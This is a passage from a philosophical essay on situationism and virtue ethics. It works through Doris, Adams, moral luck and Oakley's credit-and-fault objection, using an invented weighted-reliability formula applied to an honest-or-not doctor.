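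Doris warns readers about the word "modular". In cognitive science, a module is often a part of the mind that uses only its own restricted information, which is why a visual illusion persists after you learn it is one. Doris points out that dispositions isolated in this way might be hard to combine into anything like courage, and he expects Adams would reject the comparison.

In his reply, Adams says that physical strength and a good memory are excellences of a person but not virtues. This follows from his definition, since a strong back may help someone pull a stranger out of a river but is not a way of caring about the stranger. Adams also grants that being a responsible person is a virtue, and that part of it is taking ownership of various kinds of luck in one's life. He considers this a fairly particular point, outside the general part of his theory. It may matter more than he suggests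 for people with frail virtues, who could at least recognise how much of their good record they owe to never having been put under pressure.

Some disagreements remain, although Adams has moved some way towards Doris's recommendation, in *Lack of Character*, to give up broad terms such as "honesty" and "bravery". By 2015 Adams doubted that honesty and bravery are unified psychological kinds, and he questioned whether moral education needs to be so committed to the traditional list of virtues. But he did not conclude that character is a poor thing to evaluate. He still thought of good motives as virtues, and he preferred real traits that people can have one without another over Annas's ideal of a single unified virtue, which she does not claim to find in anyone. Adams and Doris might make the same predictions about a doctor and still respond differently when a patient asks whether she is honest.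 Doris would tell the patient to ask about something narrower, while Adams can say that she has a real virtue with limits.

Doris and Adams also differ over how unreliable a trait can be and still count as a virtue. Doris jokes in the 2010 paper that a superb batting average would be a disastrous record of marital fidelity. Adams is more willing to admire a trait that sometimes fails. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because it is about what is worth admiring rather than how often people fail.

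*Possibility of Virtue* distinguishes the objection that virtues don't exist from the objection that they contribute little to predicting and explaining what people do. Adams answers the first better than the second. If the doctor's honesty is modular, probabilistic and frail, it can be real and admirable but still a poor guide to how she would behave in a situation unlike any she has been in.

Doris's definition does not remove this difficulty, because it gives each trait a single probability for all the situations that should elicit it. The doctor may be almost certain to tell the truth at a routine appointment and almost certain to lie under threat. Her overall probability of telling the truth depends on how much weight each kind of situation gets, which "markedly above chance" does not specify.

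## How to weight situations, with a worked example

The simplest way to make unlikely failures count for little is to weight each kind of situation by how often it arises. The formula below uses this rule to reconstruct the probabilistic idea. It is not Adams's, since he offers no way of calculating virtue.

W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* gives one practical reason psychologists take averages. A person's average shyness is easier to predict than their shyness at a particular moment, because the variations tend to cancel out. An average might likewise describe the doctor well even if nobody can be sure what she will tell her next patient.

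### The doctor's score

Let *s* be the share of all the relevant situations that belong to one kind, and *p* the probability that the agent behaves well in a situation of that kind. Multiplying the two for each kind and adding up the results gives the agent's weighted reliability:

weighted reliability = *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*p*ₙ

The shares add up to 1, so the score runs from 0, for someone who always behaves badly, to 1, for someone who never does.

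To apply this to the doctor, suppose she is a little less truthful than her spotless record suggested, and occasionally tells a lie like the one about the unread file. In ordinary consultations, which make up 95 per cent of the total, she is truthful 99 per cent of the time. In another 4.99 per cent she is under some pressure, perhaps because the bad news is partly her own fault, and she is truthful 80 per cent of the time. In the remaining 0.01 per cent someone makes an extreme threat, and she always lies. These numbers are invented, but they show how the formula behaves:

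(0.95 × 0.99) + (0.0499 × 0.80) + (0.0001 × 0) = 0.9804

If she always told the truth under threat, her score would rise only to 0.9805. She would gain more by raising her truthfulness in ordinary consultations from 99 per cent to 99.02 per cent.

Even a share of 0.0001 exaggerates the importance of the threat. A doctor with 3,000 consultations a year has 90,000 in thirty years, so that share would mean about nine extreme threats in her career. For a threat that will almost certainly never come, the share would be far smaller, and her response to it would make no visible difference to the score.

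### Counting what is at stake

A lie that leaves a patient's cancer untreated should arguably count more than a lie about a file. The formula can allow for this by multiplying each share by a number for the stakes, then dividing by the sum of these products so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the stakes are 1 in an ordinary consultation, 10 in a pressured one and 1,000 under the extreme threat.

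| Kind of consultation | Share | Probability of telling the truth | Stakes | Share × stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Pressured | 0.0499 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.499 |
| Extreme threat | 0.0001 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 1.549. Multiplying each entry by the probability of telling the truth in that situation and adding the results gives 1.3397. Dividing this by 1.549 gives a score of 0.865. If the doctor always told the truth under threat, the score would be 0.929. The rare case now matters because it has about 6 per cent of the total weight instead of 0.01 per cent.

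This result depends on both the share and the stakes. If only one consultation in a hundred million involved such a threat, the stakes would have to be ten million, not 1,000, to have the same effect. Weighting by stakes therefore makes a rare situation important only when a failure there would be bad enough to make up for its rarity.

It is also unclear whose stakes to count. The patient could die if the doctor hides his cancer, whether or not anyone threatens her. The threat is extreme because it endangers her child, which gives her a reason to lie. If the formula included that danger in the stakes, a better excuse would make her lie count more heavily against her. Vranas (2004), in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, grants that it may not be deplorable to give up state secrets under torture that would break almost anyone. Readers who agree will want to give a failure less weight as the pressure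 increases, which could cancel some or all of the extra weight from the stakes.

Motives, as well as consequences, may justify giving a situation extra weight. Sorensen (2014), in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, asks how much praise or blame people deserve for what they would have done. He thinks situations closest to the actual one generally count most, but a more distant one may count as much if the agent's motives in it are especially good or evil. On this view, a doctor who would hide a patient's cancer for the pleasure of watching the patient die might deserve a severe judgement even if she is very unlikely to get the chance.

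### Whose situations to use

The calculation used the situations in the doctor's own working life. This makes sense for a patient at her clinic, who wants to know how far he can rely on her there. It is less fair for comparing people, because someone who faces few temptations will score well even if they would easily give in to one.

The formula could instead use the situations that make up a normal human life, but normal lives differ. Siscoe reports Annas's view that the Stoics of ancient Rome were not fully virtuous because they tolerated slavery. Someone today might be just as willing to tolerate it if everyone around them did, but never be in that situation. If the formula uses each person's own life, this willingness lowers the Roman's score for justice but not the modern person's. If it uses a modern life for both, the failing affects neither score.

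A third possibility is to use the situations typical of a profession. All doctors would then be judged on the same imaginary list of consultations, much as learner drivers take the same test. Sorensen considers a more extreme version, in which only performance under standard conditions matters, not actual conduct. He rejects it because it would be very strange if a driver's actual accidents had nothing to do with how well she drives. But his objection does not apply if we compare doctors using a standard list and treat their actual conduct as evidence of how they would do on it.

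None of these lists gives special weight to what the doctor has actually done. Sorensen thinks we should give actual conduct special weight when we praise or blame someone. In one of his examples, Veronica and Wendy are near a drowning toddler. Neither can see him, but each would try to save him if she did. The wind then moves the trees so that only Veronica sees him, and she rescues him. Sorensen finds Veronica more praiseworthy than Wendy, even if the "toddler" turns out to be a large doll.

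If the two women are otherwise alike, the formula gives them the same weighted reliability and misses the difference Sorensen sees. That would be a serious defect in a measure of praise, but less serious in a measure of character. Wendy is as ready to save a child as Veronica is, and it would be odd to call her less kind because of the wind. Sorensen accepts that unrealised possibilities matter. In another example, Zander is kind to a stranger in the one situation that arises, but would be callous in all the others. Sorensen says that if only the actual situation counted, we would have to praise Zander, and that few people would accept this.

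Some situations may not belong on the list. Piovarchy (2023), in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, argues that stress, ambiguity and unfamiliarity can temporarily damage a person's ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, so many of the situationists' experiments may not test the trait in question. If a threat to the doctor's child would leave her unable to think about her patient, it arguably does not test her honesty. Leaving it out raises her stakes-weighted score from 0.865 to 0.925, almost as much as if she always told the truth under threat. But this argument is easy to abuse, because every temptation involves some stress. It is convincing only if there is evidence, apart from the lie itself, that the threat would leave her unable to tell the truth.

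### How finely to divide them

The example divides the doctor's consultations into three kinds, but it could just as well have used three hundred. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris expects local traits to be extremely fine-grained. If he is right, the doctor may behave quite differently from one "pressured consultation" to another.

This does not affect the simple score. Suppose that, under pressure, the doctor lies whenever she has made a mistake herself and otherwise always tells the truth. If her own mistakes account for a fifth of the pressured consultations, she still tells the truth in 80 per cent of them, and her score is still 0.9804. Similarly, a philosopher who invents a thousand slightly different versions of a threat does not increase its total weight, because the versions divide the original threat's share among them. Sorensen notes that talk of the "number" or "proportion"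 of possible situations is awkward, since there are infinitely many, and he mentions probabilities as an alternative.

The division can change the score substantially once stakes are included. Suppose the stakes are 40 when the consultation involves her own mistakes and 2.5 in the other pressured consultations. The average stakes under pressure are still 10, and she still tells the truth there 80 per cent of the time. But all her lies under pressure fall where the stakes are highest, so her stakes-weighted score drops from 0.865 to 0.672. The finer division is more accurate here because it shows that the lies she tells under pressure are about her own mistakes. It also requires more knowledge than most people have of one another, and the rarer a kind of situation is, the less of it anyone is likely to have seen.

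### Where to set the threshold

To judge from a score whether the doctor is honest, someone has to decide how high the score must be. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver, among others, had compared traits to batting averages, and Doris aimed his joke about marital fidelity at that comparison. An average of .400, or a hit in 40 per cent of turns at bat, is superb in baseball, but being faithful only 40 per cent of the time would ruin a marriage.

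The comparison shows that the threshold must depend on the trait, but it also raises the question of what to count. A batting average has a clear denominator because everyone agrees on what counts as a turn at bat, but there is no agreed unit for fidelity. If every day is an opportunity, a husband who is unfaithful once a year scores 0.997, and his wife may still leave him. She probably cares more about whether he is unfaithful at all than about how many days he was faithful.

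The doctor has a similar problem. With 3,000 consultations a year, her high score of 0.9804 still means about 59 untruths, or more than one a week. Whether she counts as honest depends largely on what these untruths are, and hardly at all on what she would do under an extreme threat. Anyone who applies the formula should probably worry more about her ordinary lapses, which make up nearly half of the 59.

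The threshold can also depend on circumstances. Siscoe describes Christine Swanton's account, in which a virtue is a disposition to respond in an excellent "or good enough" way. Swanton thinks standards should take account of the catastrophe, scarcity and conflict people live with. Siscoe rejects this idea for honesty. A threshold that varies with circumstances is more realistic than demanding a score of 1, but it needs a limit. If the standard fell to match whatever people did, doctors in a hospital where everyone lied could count as honest.

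Psychology does not settle how high the threshold can be. According to Romero, Doris has recently argued that we cannot expect character traits to have a large influence on behaviour, because effects in psychology are usually small to moderate. By the convention he uses, a correlation of .1 is small, .3 is medium and .5 is large. But a correlation measures how closely differences between people match differences in their behaviour. If every doctor told the truth 99 per cent of the time, they would all score 0.99, even though differences in honesty would explain almost nothing about their behaviour.

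Vranas has a deeper objection to averages. He finds it implausible that character works like a grade point average, in which enough A's can make up for many C's. His example is a man who rescues people from burning buildings and volunteers at a camp for blind children, but also swindles old people out of their savings and commits perjury for money. Vranas calls this man "indeterminate" rather than good, bad, or somewhere in between, because judging character presupposes more consistency than he has. Vranas would judge the man only within narrower ranges of situations.

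An average can hide what matters most. One doctor might lie to 2 per cent of her patients more or less at random, while another lies to every patient from a minority that makes up 2 per cent of her practice. Both would score 0.98 for honesty. That score is still useful, because it gives the probability that a patient chosen at random would hear the truth. But someone judging the second doctor's character needs to know whom she lies to, and a patient from that minority needs to know it even more.

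### Whether a vice needs less

A nurse who is gentle with 199 patients out of 200 but torments the other when nobody is watching is still cruel. This supports Doris's suggestion that vices may require much less consistency than virtues. Ordinary judgement may work in a similar way. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2022), in *Different Algorithmic Models Underlie Virtue and Vice Attributions*, modelled how people revise their views of others' character and concluded that different models fit judgements of virtue and of vice. However, this finding does not settle how people ought to judge character.

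Weighting situations by their stakes may explain the case without a separate threshold. If tormenting a patient counts 200 times as much as an ordinary act of care, the nurse's score falls from 0.995 to about 0.5. *Consistency of character and the character of evil* describes an approach to evil character that also combines frequency with severity. Under this approach, someone is evil through cruelty if they tend to perform many cruel acts and also the cruellest ones.

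A situation can also deserve weight when the stakes are low. A man who pinches his small brother whenever their parents leave the room does little harm, but he may still be cruel. This is partly because most people are hardly ever cruel for pleasure, so even a few such acts are strong evidence about someone's character. A low threshold for calling someone cruel therefore seems right, provided the acts come from a lasting tendency. Hurka (2006) points out in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions* that people apply words like "brave" and "generous" both to lasting traits and to single acts or feelings. A nurse who slaps a patient once, on the worst night of her career, has done something cruel, but this does not make her a cruel person.

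Thresholds for opposite traits can contradict each other if they use the same score. Suppose a person counts as honest with a score of at least 0.98, but counts as dishonest if they lie in at least 1 per cent of situations. The doctor, who scores 0.9804, would then be both honest and dishonest. This is less of a problem for kindness and cruelty, which can have separate scores because failing to be kind is usually not cruel. For example, someone who walks past a beggar misses a chance to be kind but is not being cruel.

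A low threshold for vice also makes it more important to discount remote scenarios. Siscoe observes that a stick one degree off straight is already bent. If cruelty had a similarly low threshold and every imaginable situation counted, almost everyone would be cruel, since almost anyone could become a torturer in some remote enough possible world. Sorensen ignores such worlds because they "indict us all, or all of us not at all".

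### Moving the doctor to a war zone

Suppose the doctor goes to work in a war zone, where armed men sometimes order her to lie to a patient. Ordinary consultations now make up 70 per cent of the total, pressured ones 29 per cent and extreme threats 1 per cent. She is as likely as before to tell the truth in each kind of consultation, but her simple score falls from 0.980 to 0.925 and her stakes-weighted score from 0.865 to 0.22. The scores therefore depend on how often she faces each kind of situation, as well as on her honesty.

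One reply accepts that the moral value of her trait has changed. In *Response to my Critics* (2004), Julia Driver defends the view that factors outside the agent, such as consequences, determine the moral quality of character traits. A trait that helps patients in one place could then be less valuable in another. But this does not show that the doctor herself has changed, any more than a coat changes when it becomes less useful in summer. Adams also cannot use this reply, because he refuses to define virtue by its benefits.

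Someone who follows Swanton could instead lower the threshold in the war zone, where honesty is harder. The doctor might then count as honest in both places, although the threshold would have to drop very far on the stakes-weighted score. Doris and Vranas could avoid a single verdict by saying that she is honest in ordinary consultations and dishonest under threat, which is true both before and after the flight.

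Another reply is that the score doesn't measure character. *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* presents character as a more or less consistent set of motivations, including a person's desires, beliefs, goals and values. The doctor's motivations don't change when she boards the plane. Similarly, a wine glass is just as fragile in a cupboard as on a ship in a storm, although it is more likely to break on the ship.

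This last reply seems the most convincing, partly because the formula's probabilities of telling the truth in each kind of consultation describe the doctor, while its shares describe the place where she works. The flight changed only the shares. Scoring all doctors on one fixed list of situations would keep her score the same in both places and allow fair comparisons, but the score would no longer predict how often patients in the war zone hear the truth. Those patients need the average for the war zone, while someone who wants to know what she is like needs the separate probabilities, including the zero for extreme threats. Those probabilities don't settle whether she is honest without a further argument about how much the zero should count.

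## Credit and fault: agents who guard against their own failures

Two doctors can be equally likely to lie in every kind of situation, even though only one has done anything about her weakness. Oakley grants that probabilistic accounts are initially plausible, but thinks it is a mistake to rely on them alone when attributing virtues, because they are not sensitive enough to credit and fault. He argues that credit and fault matter once people have developed "insurance strategies and protective capacities" against responding badly to particular events.

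Such protective strategies can keep a person out of a situation or help them behave better in it. A man who drinks too much can stop going to bars, or he can go with a friend who will take the glass out of his hand. In the formula for weighted reliability, staying away lowers the share of situations in which he is tempted, while bringing the friend raises the probability that he behaves well when tempted.

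### Two doctors with the same score

Suppose Ruth and Helen are doctors who find it very hard to admit their mistakes. Each would lie about a mistake if she thought the patient would never find out. Both their clinics automatically give patients a copy of their records, so there is hardly ever any point in lying. Ruth's clinic was already doing this when she arrived, because it saved on phone calls. Helen persuaded her clinic to start after she caught herself misleading a patient about a delayed diagnosis.

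Suppose the copies fail to go out in one relevant consultation in a thousand. If each doctor lies whenever that happens and tells the truth 99 per cent of the time otherwise, both have a weighted reliability of about 0.989. Judging them on a standard list of consultations at clinics that don't send copies would lower both scores equally. Neither method shows that Helen arranged her own protection and Ruth did not.

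A defender of probabilities could reply that if both doctors changed jobs, Helen would try to set up the same system at her new clinic and Ruth would not, so Helen is more reliable across the range of places where they might work. This is a good reply, and it gives patients a reason to prefer Helen. But if both doctors will almost certainly stay where they are until they retire, the account has to give those other clinics very little weight, just as it does extreme threats. The difference between their scores then nearly disappears, even though Helen has done something for her patients that Ruth has not.

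Both deserve credit for telling the truth in ordinary consultations. Helen also deserves credit for noticing her weakness and guarding against it, but Ruth deserves none for rarely facing temptation. Neither deserves credit for an ability to resist temptation, because both lack that ability.

In *Moral Luck Defended*, Hanna (2012) describes Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows he would break the promise if he drove past while it was open, so he regularly avoids doing so. Hanna doesn't think Jimmy is blameworthy for what he would do if he drove past. In Hanna's view, people are blameworthy for responding too weakly to reasons, and Jimmy responds to his reasons for keeping the promise by taking another road.

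Hanna also considers someone who would act admirably in a certain situation but avoids that situation for despicable reasons. A man might know that he would give his destitute brother money if they met, and so make sure they never meet. It would be strange to praise him for generosity he has deliberately avoided showing. In both examples, what people do about their own dispositions affects what they deserve, and a probability alone does not capture this.

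### Whether avoiding the test is virtue or prudence

If Helen took her precaution only to avoid lawsuits, it shows that she was prudent, not that she was honest. But if she wanted her patients to know the truth even on days when she would rather they didn't, the precaution is itself a way of favouring the truth, which Adams takes honesty to involve. In that case, it is part of her honesty as well as a support for it.

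It is still not the same as being able to resist. In *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, Long argues that people can deserve credit for good behaviour that comes easily to them, for two reasons. They may have struggled to become people who find it easy, as a hurdler trains for years before clearing hurdles without apparent effort. They may also be able to resist stronger temptations than any they now face. Long finds this second idea in Aristotle, who holds that a temperate person has no strong bad appetites but could master them if they arose. Helen can claim credit for the first reason but not the second.

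Avoidance can also fail. Hanna allows that Jimmy might end up outside the McDonald's through forgetfulness or bad luck, and so may have strong reasons to try to change his disposition instead of just planning a route that avoids the restaurant. Helen may have similar reasons, since her system sometimes breaks down. Someone who guards against her weakness and also works on it has a better claim to honesty than someone who only guards against it.

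Adding up credit would not measure virtue either. Long imagines constantly resisting a powerful urge to kidnap people and torture them to death. He would deserve credit for resisting, but nobody would regard him as a moral ideal. In a much milder case, a doctor who has never wanted to hide her mistakes may deserve less credit than Helen and still be more honest. Oakley can be right that probabilities leave something out even if virtue is not simply probability plus credit.

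It is also wrong to avoid some tests. Nobody needs Jimmy to be at McDonald's, but patients often need a doctor in the room. Suppose a surgeon always sends a junior colleague to tell families that a patient has died, because he knows he would make up a comforting story. He tells no lies, but he lets down the families and the colleague. Long, borrowing an example from Karen Stohr, says that people who have to break such news should feel some reluctance, because there would be something wrong with someone who enjoyed it. So the surgeon's reluctance is not in itself a defect, and he should not deal with his tendency to lie by arranging never to feel it.

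People still shouldn't go looking for tests. Long cites Aristotle's view that it would be wicked to seek out war for the chance to be brave. Helen's precaution spares her temptation, but it still gives her patients the truth, which is what they need. A firefighter who arranges to be off duty whenever a serious fire is likely doesn't give anyone the help they need.

### Failures people could have prepared for

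Fault can also begin long before the failure. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel describes a truck driver who runs over a child. If the driver has done nothing wrong, he will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself. If he neglected to have his brakes checked, and this contributed to the death, he will blame himself for it. Yet he would have blamed himself only slightly for the same neglect if no child had run into the road.

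Suppose a doctor gives a routine injection and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. The doctor, who has skipped the clinic's annual emergency drill for ten years, panics and runs out of the room. At another clinic, a doctor who has never missed a drill runs away when a lorry crashes through the waiting-room wall, leaving injured patients behind. Both may be at fault for running. But the first is also at fault for being unprepared, because anyone who gives injections knows that such reactions happen, whereas it is hard to say how the second should have prepared.

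If the two emergencies are equally rare, the simple formula discounts both failures equally, even if people could have foreseen only one of the emergencies. It also leaves out useful evidence, such as the first doctor's skipped drills. A colleague who knows about them can fault her even if none of her patients ever has a reaction, just as a mechanic can fault a driver whose worn brakes have not yet caused a crash.

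How much people ought to prepare still depends partly on how likely the situation is, as well as on how much harm a failure would do and how much trouble it is to prepare. Hanna describes Jenny, who has always lived in a peaceful, isolated utopia and so has not developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny. She would collaborate if she lived under something like the Nazi regime. Hanna argues that Jenny has no strong reason to worry about this, because such conditions are so remote from her life. If he is right, the probability of a situation affects how much a failure in it counts against someone, because it affects what she had reason to prepare for. A doctor who has never received a threat can hardly be at fault for not practising her response to one, though it would be different if her predecessor had received several.

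Some philosophers would ask more of Jenny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) mentions an obligation to cultivate qualities that prepare people to act well in whatever circumstances arise. Nobody can rehearse every disaster, but some qualities are useful in many of them. Although Milgram's subjects could not have prepared for being told to give electric shocks, they could have practised refusing people in authority, since most adults have had many chances to do so.

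### The man who left Germany

Ruth's good luck is mild compared with that of a man Nagel imagines, who left Germany for business reasons in 1930 and led a quiet, harmless life in Argentina. If he had stayed, he might have become an officer in a concentration camp. Nagel calls this luck in one's circumstances, and it is a kind of moral luck if it affects how much praise or blame a person deserves. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Luck of Oskar Groening* applies the idea to a real defendant, the "Bookkeeper of Auschwitz", who counted money taken from prisoners. Some philosophers think we should consider his bad luck in having the chance to join the SS in 1942 when we judge him morally.

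The case is troubling because it seems unfair to judge people for things they could not control. Suppose the emigrant would certainly have served in the camp if he had stayed. Then only a business decision separates him from a man who did serve, and he did not make that decision to avoid becoming a Nazi. If people deserve different judgements only for differences within their control, the two men seem equally blameworthy.

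The philosopher Norvin Richards accepts something close to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that people deserve to be judged for what they would have done, but that what they actually do is often our strongest evidence of it. On this view, luck affects which judgements are warranted without affecting which are true. We may therefore not be entitled to treat the emigrant as we treat the camp officer, even if he deserves the same treatment.

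Michael Zimmerman goes further by distinguishing what people are responsible for from how responsible they are. The emigrant committed no crime, so he is responsible for nothing, but Zimmerman holds that he is still as blameworthy as the officer because he would freely have done the same things in the same position. This view is hard to accept because it implies that almost everyone is deeply blameworthy, and also praiseworthy, because of what they would freely have done in countless situations they never faced.

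Nagel thinks that people who never faced the test are not "similarly culpable", even if they would have failed it. He regards the resulting conflict with our ideas about control as a paradox and offers no solution. Hanna argues for the same view of blame. The emigrant may be easy to manipulate and too ready to defer to authority, and these weaknesses reflect badly on him, but not as badly as serving in a camp would. Hanna adds that if Zimmerman were right, Jimmy would be as much to blame as someone who broke the promise. Zimmerman's defenders could reply that only situations a person can't avoid should count. But Hanna calls it absurd that Jimmy would then become as blameworthy as a promise-breaker if the McDonald's closed down, because he could no longer control whether he drove past it while it was open.

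Zimmerman's view still fails if probabilities replace certainties. One of his examples is Georg, an assassin who can't take his shot because a truck blocks the line of sight. Zimmerman says that if there was a 99 per cent probability that Georg would otherwise have fired, he is either 99 per cent as responsible as a successful assassin or 99 per cent likely to be equally responsible. Hanna asks us to imagine that the truck moves and Georg decides not to shoot. It was still true that he would probably shoot, but he is plainly not 99 per cent as responsible as a murderer. An account of what people deserve therefore can't convert the probability of an act into a matching amount of blame.

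Philip Swenson tries to remove the unfairness in another way, by arguing that people deserve more praise for passing harder tests. In his example, Alice comes across a drowning child, while Claire, who would probably have attempted a rescue too, meets nobody. Suppose Alice has a 90 per cent chance of rescuing the child, and would deserve 10 units of praise if she did and 90 units of blame if she didn't. What she can expect to deserve is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 90) = 0, the same as Claire, so the luck of being tested gave her no advantage. For someone with only an even chance of going through with the rescue, the praise for success would have to equal the blame for failure. This fits the common idea that doing the right thing deserves more praise when it is harder. However, the units are artificial, and it is not obvious why praise and blame should always balance.

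Nagel and Hanna have the better case on blame. The officer has victims who can hold his acts against him, while the emigrant has none. Nagel and Hanna's view also fits the special weight that Sorensen gives to actual conduct.

But if the two men were alike in every respect when one of them boarded the ship, they had the same character, including the same vices. Nagel himself says that an envious person still has the vice even if he controls it and warmly congratulates his rivals. We can therefore blame the emigrant much less and still think he was no better a man in 1930 than the one who stayed.

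Helen watches for her own weakness and acts to protect her patients from it. If she does so consistently, that is a lasting feature of her character and a reason to attribute more honesty to her than to Ruth, as well as more credit. Her case therefore still supports Oakley's objection, even if credit and fault can sometimes affect praise and blame without affecting virtue. That seems to happen with pure luck, as with the two Germans, because the wind or a business trip changes what people do without changing what they are like.

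### What doctors owe their patients

Oakley applies his argument to medical training. He holds that graduates should develop the dispositions they need to protect patients' welfare against harmful influences, even those they may meet only rarely. These might include a drug company's hospitality, fear of infection, or a senior surgeon who shouts at anyone who questions him. Patients often can't see these influences and can't easily protect themselves against them. Doctors have also agreed to look after people when things go wrong, so they have more reason to prepare than passers-by do.

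He also argues that repeated failures to uphold the proper goals of medicine in emergencies "might indeed be diagnostic" of whether a practitioner has the relevant medical virtue. This claim is much weaker than the strict test, because the failures must be repeated and even then only might be diagnostic. It still conflicts with the simple weighted score, which failures in rare emergencies would hardly change.

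Repeated failures deserve attention because a first failure may reveal a weakness that the agent could not have known about. A doctor who runs from her first emergency can retrain, ask for a partner on night shifts, or move to work in which nobody's life depends on her staying calm. If she does none of these things and runs again, the second failure is worse than the first, even if the emergencies are identical, because she knew about the danger and left her patients exposed to it. A doctor who had taken every reasonable step and still froze would be less at fault, though her patients would be no safer.

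Rules can give doctors some of this protection. Oakley, in *Developing a better targeted virtue ethics approach to medical regulation*, proposes judging policies partly by how they affect doctors' dispositions, including whether they lead doctors to prioritize the right considerations when prescribing. A ban on gifts from drug companies might improve prescribing without making any doctor more virtuous. A doctor who merely works under the ban is in Ruth's position, while one who campaigned for it because she had noticed how the gifts affected her is in Helen's.

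Institutions can also create the pressures that doctors need virtue to withstand. In *Practitioner Courage and Ethical Health Care Environments*, Oakley (2015) complains, following Ann Hamric, John Arras and Margaret Mohrmann, that accounts of courage in health care often gloss over deeper problems in the underlying systems. A nurse who keeps quiet about a dangerous surgeon after seeing two colleagues fired for speaking up has failed her patients, but much of the fault lies with the managers who fired them.

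## The reasons behind the behaviour

A nurse who keeps quiet about a dangerous surgeon may be afraid of losing her job, or she may not care what happens to his patients. A colleague who knows only how often she would stay silent can't tell which. The reasons condition requires people to judge behaviour, including failures, by the reasons that produced it.

Oakley states such a condition for remote scenarios in a chapter of Birondo and Braun's collection *Virtue's Reasons* (2017). Birondo and Braun paraphrase his view in their *Introduction*, saying that imagining such a scenario helps us judge someone's virtue only if we take account of all the reasons the person has for acting. They attribute no such condition to Adams and describe his account only as a looser, probabilistic one. Reasons still matter to Adams, who counts tendencies to act from particular motives among the virtues, but this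 is a claim about what a virtue is. Oakley's condition concerns when an imagined failure is evidence that someone lacks a virtue.

### The shopkeeper

Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because it is good for business. Suppose the woman who runs the shop opposite charges the same prices because she thinks it wrong to cheat people. As long as cheating is bad for business, both may have the same weighted reliability. But he is honest only when it is profitable, so he would overcharge a tourist who didn't know the local prices and would never be back. The woman opposite would charge the tourist a fair price.

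Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, quotes Kant's view that when someone does what morality requires for some other reason, the match between the act and morality is "only very contingent and precarious", because such a motive will sometimes lead to right actions but often to wrong ones. Hurka points out that people may say a shopkeeper acts justly in giving the right change, even if he only wants to keep his customers. Calling an act "kind" or "brave", unlike calling it "just", always implies something about why the person did it.

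Sometimes even the tourist example would not help us tell two people apart, because they would behave alike however much was at stake. Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, quote the philosopher Nomy Arpaly on a pathologically fearless man and a well-drilled soldier. Each may defend his city as reliably as a brave man would, but Arpaly thinks that fearless or merely well-drilled actions do not express courage.

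### Removing a motive

An imagined situation can help to identify someone's reasons if it removes one possible motive and leaves what morality requires the same. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices, as morality requires, might have several motives, such as profit and respect for his customers. To test whether he depends on the profit, we can imagine a situation in which fair prices are still required but bring him no profit, changing as little else as possible. If he would still charge a fair price, some other motive is enough to move him. If he wouldn't, his fairness depended on the profit.

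Honesty can stop being profitable for the shopkeeper in more than one way. If he has sold his shop and is working one last day for a fixed wage, he gains nothing by either being fair or cheating. With the tourist, he gains by cheating, so the profit motive that used to support his honesty now gives him a reason to cheat.

Fearnley discusses both kinds of test through the example of a politician who volunteers at a food bank, partly to relieve suffering and partly to help her career. Following the philosopher Barbara Herman, Fearnley asks whether the politician would still go if going would damage her career. For example, journalists might be planning to call her a hypocrite because her own welfare reforms had driven people to food banks. Benjamin Ferguson suggests asking instead whether she would go if volunteering made no difference to her career, perhaps because no journalists were coming.

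Fearnley prefers Herman's test because the politician treats her career as a reason for or against acting, so it should still be a reason in the imagined situation. Fearnley is also mainly interested in people with two motives, either of which would have been enough alone, and such people pass Ferguson's test by definition. But both tests are useful for judging character. A politician who would volunteer unobserved, but not if it would end her career, has more compassion than one who would go only if there were cameras. Both fail Herman's test, but the first passes Ferguson's.

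The instruction to keep the moral requirement the same comes from Fearnley's reply to the philosopher Jessica Isserow. Isserow describes parents who make great sacrifices for their children, but are so devoted that they wouldn't let them bear even a very small burden to benefit many poorer children. She thinks the parents' sacrifices still deserve praise, and concludes that whether an act deserves praise doesn't depend on what the person would do in other circumstances. Fearnley answers that Isserow has changed what morality requires, and that the right test is whether the parents would make the same sacrifice in other situations where it was still right, which they probably would.

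This is a good defence of praising the sacrifices. But someone judging the parents' character also wants to know whether they are fair to other people's children, and Isserow's question is better for finding that out. The question would also help with the drilled soldier. If he would fight just as hard to plunder someone else's city, the worth of what he is defending has little to do with why he fights.

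### Why someone failed

Reasons matter just as much when people behave badly. Suppose a doctor sends a patient home without telling him that his scan shows a tumour. She might have read another patient's scan by mistake and told him, sincerely, that his was clear. Her mistake doesn't count against her honesty, though it may show that she is careless.

In *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, Badhwar applies a similar idea to bystanders. Psychologists have found in hundreds of experiments that, generally, the more people witness an emergency, the less likely it is that anyone will help. A bystander may do nothing because he sees that nobody else looks worried and concludes that nothing is wrong. Badhwar thinks that failing to help because of such a mistake can't be kind but is excusable. A bystander who does nothing because he fears looking foolish shows cowardice,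 and one who cares only about avoiding blame shows indifference. She also doesn't excuse people who deceive themselves about whether anyone needs help. By the same standard, the doctor's false belief wouldn't excuse her if she had avoided looking closely at the scan because she dreaded the conversation.

Perhaps instead another patient's heart stopped and the doctor ran to save him. She then had a competing duty, so leaving without explaining the scan was not a failure of honesty. Luvisotto and Roessler note that someone's failure to be generous may come from another virtue. An examiner who refuses to give a struggling friend extra marks, for instance, is being fair rather than mean. They add that an agent's behaviour can look inconsistent to an observer only because the two disagree about what the situation calls for.

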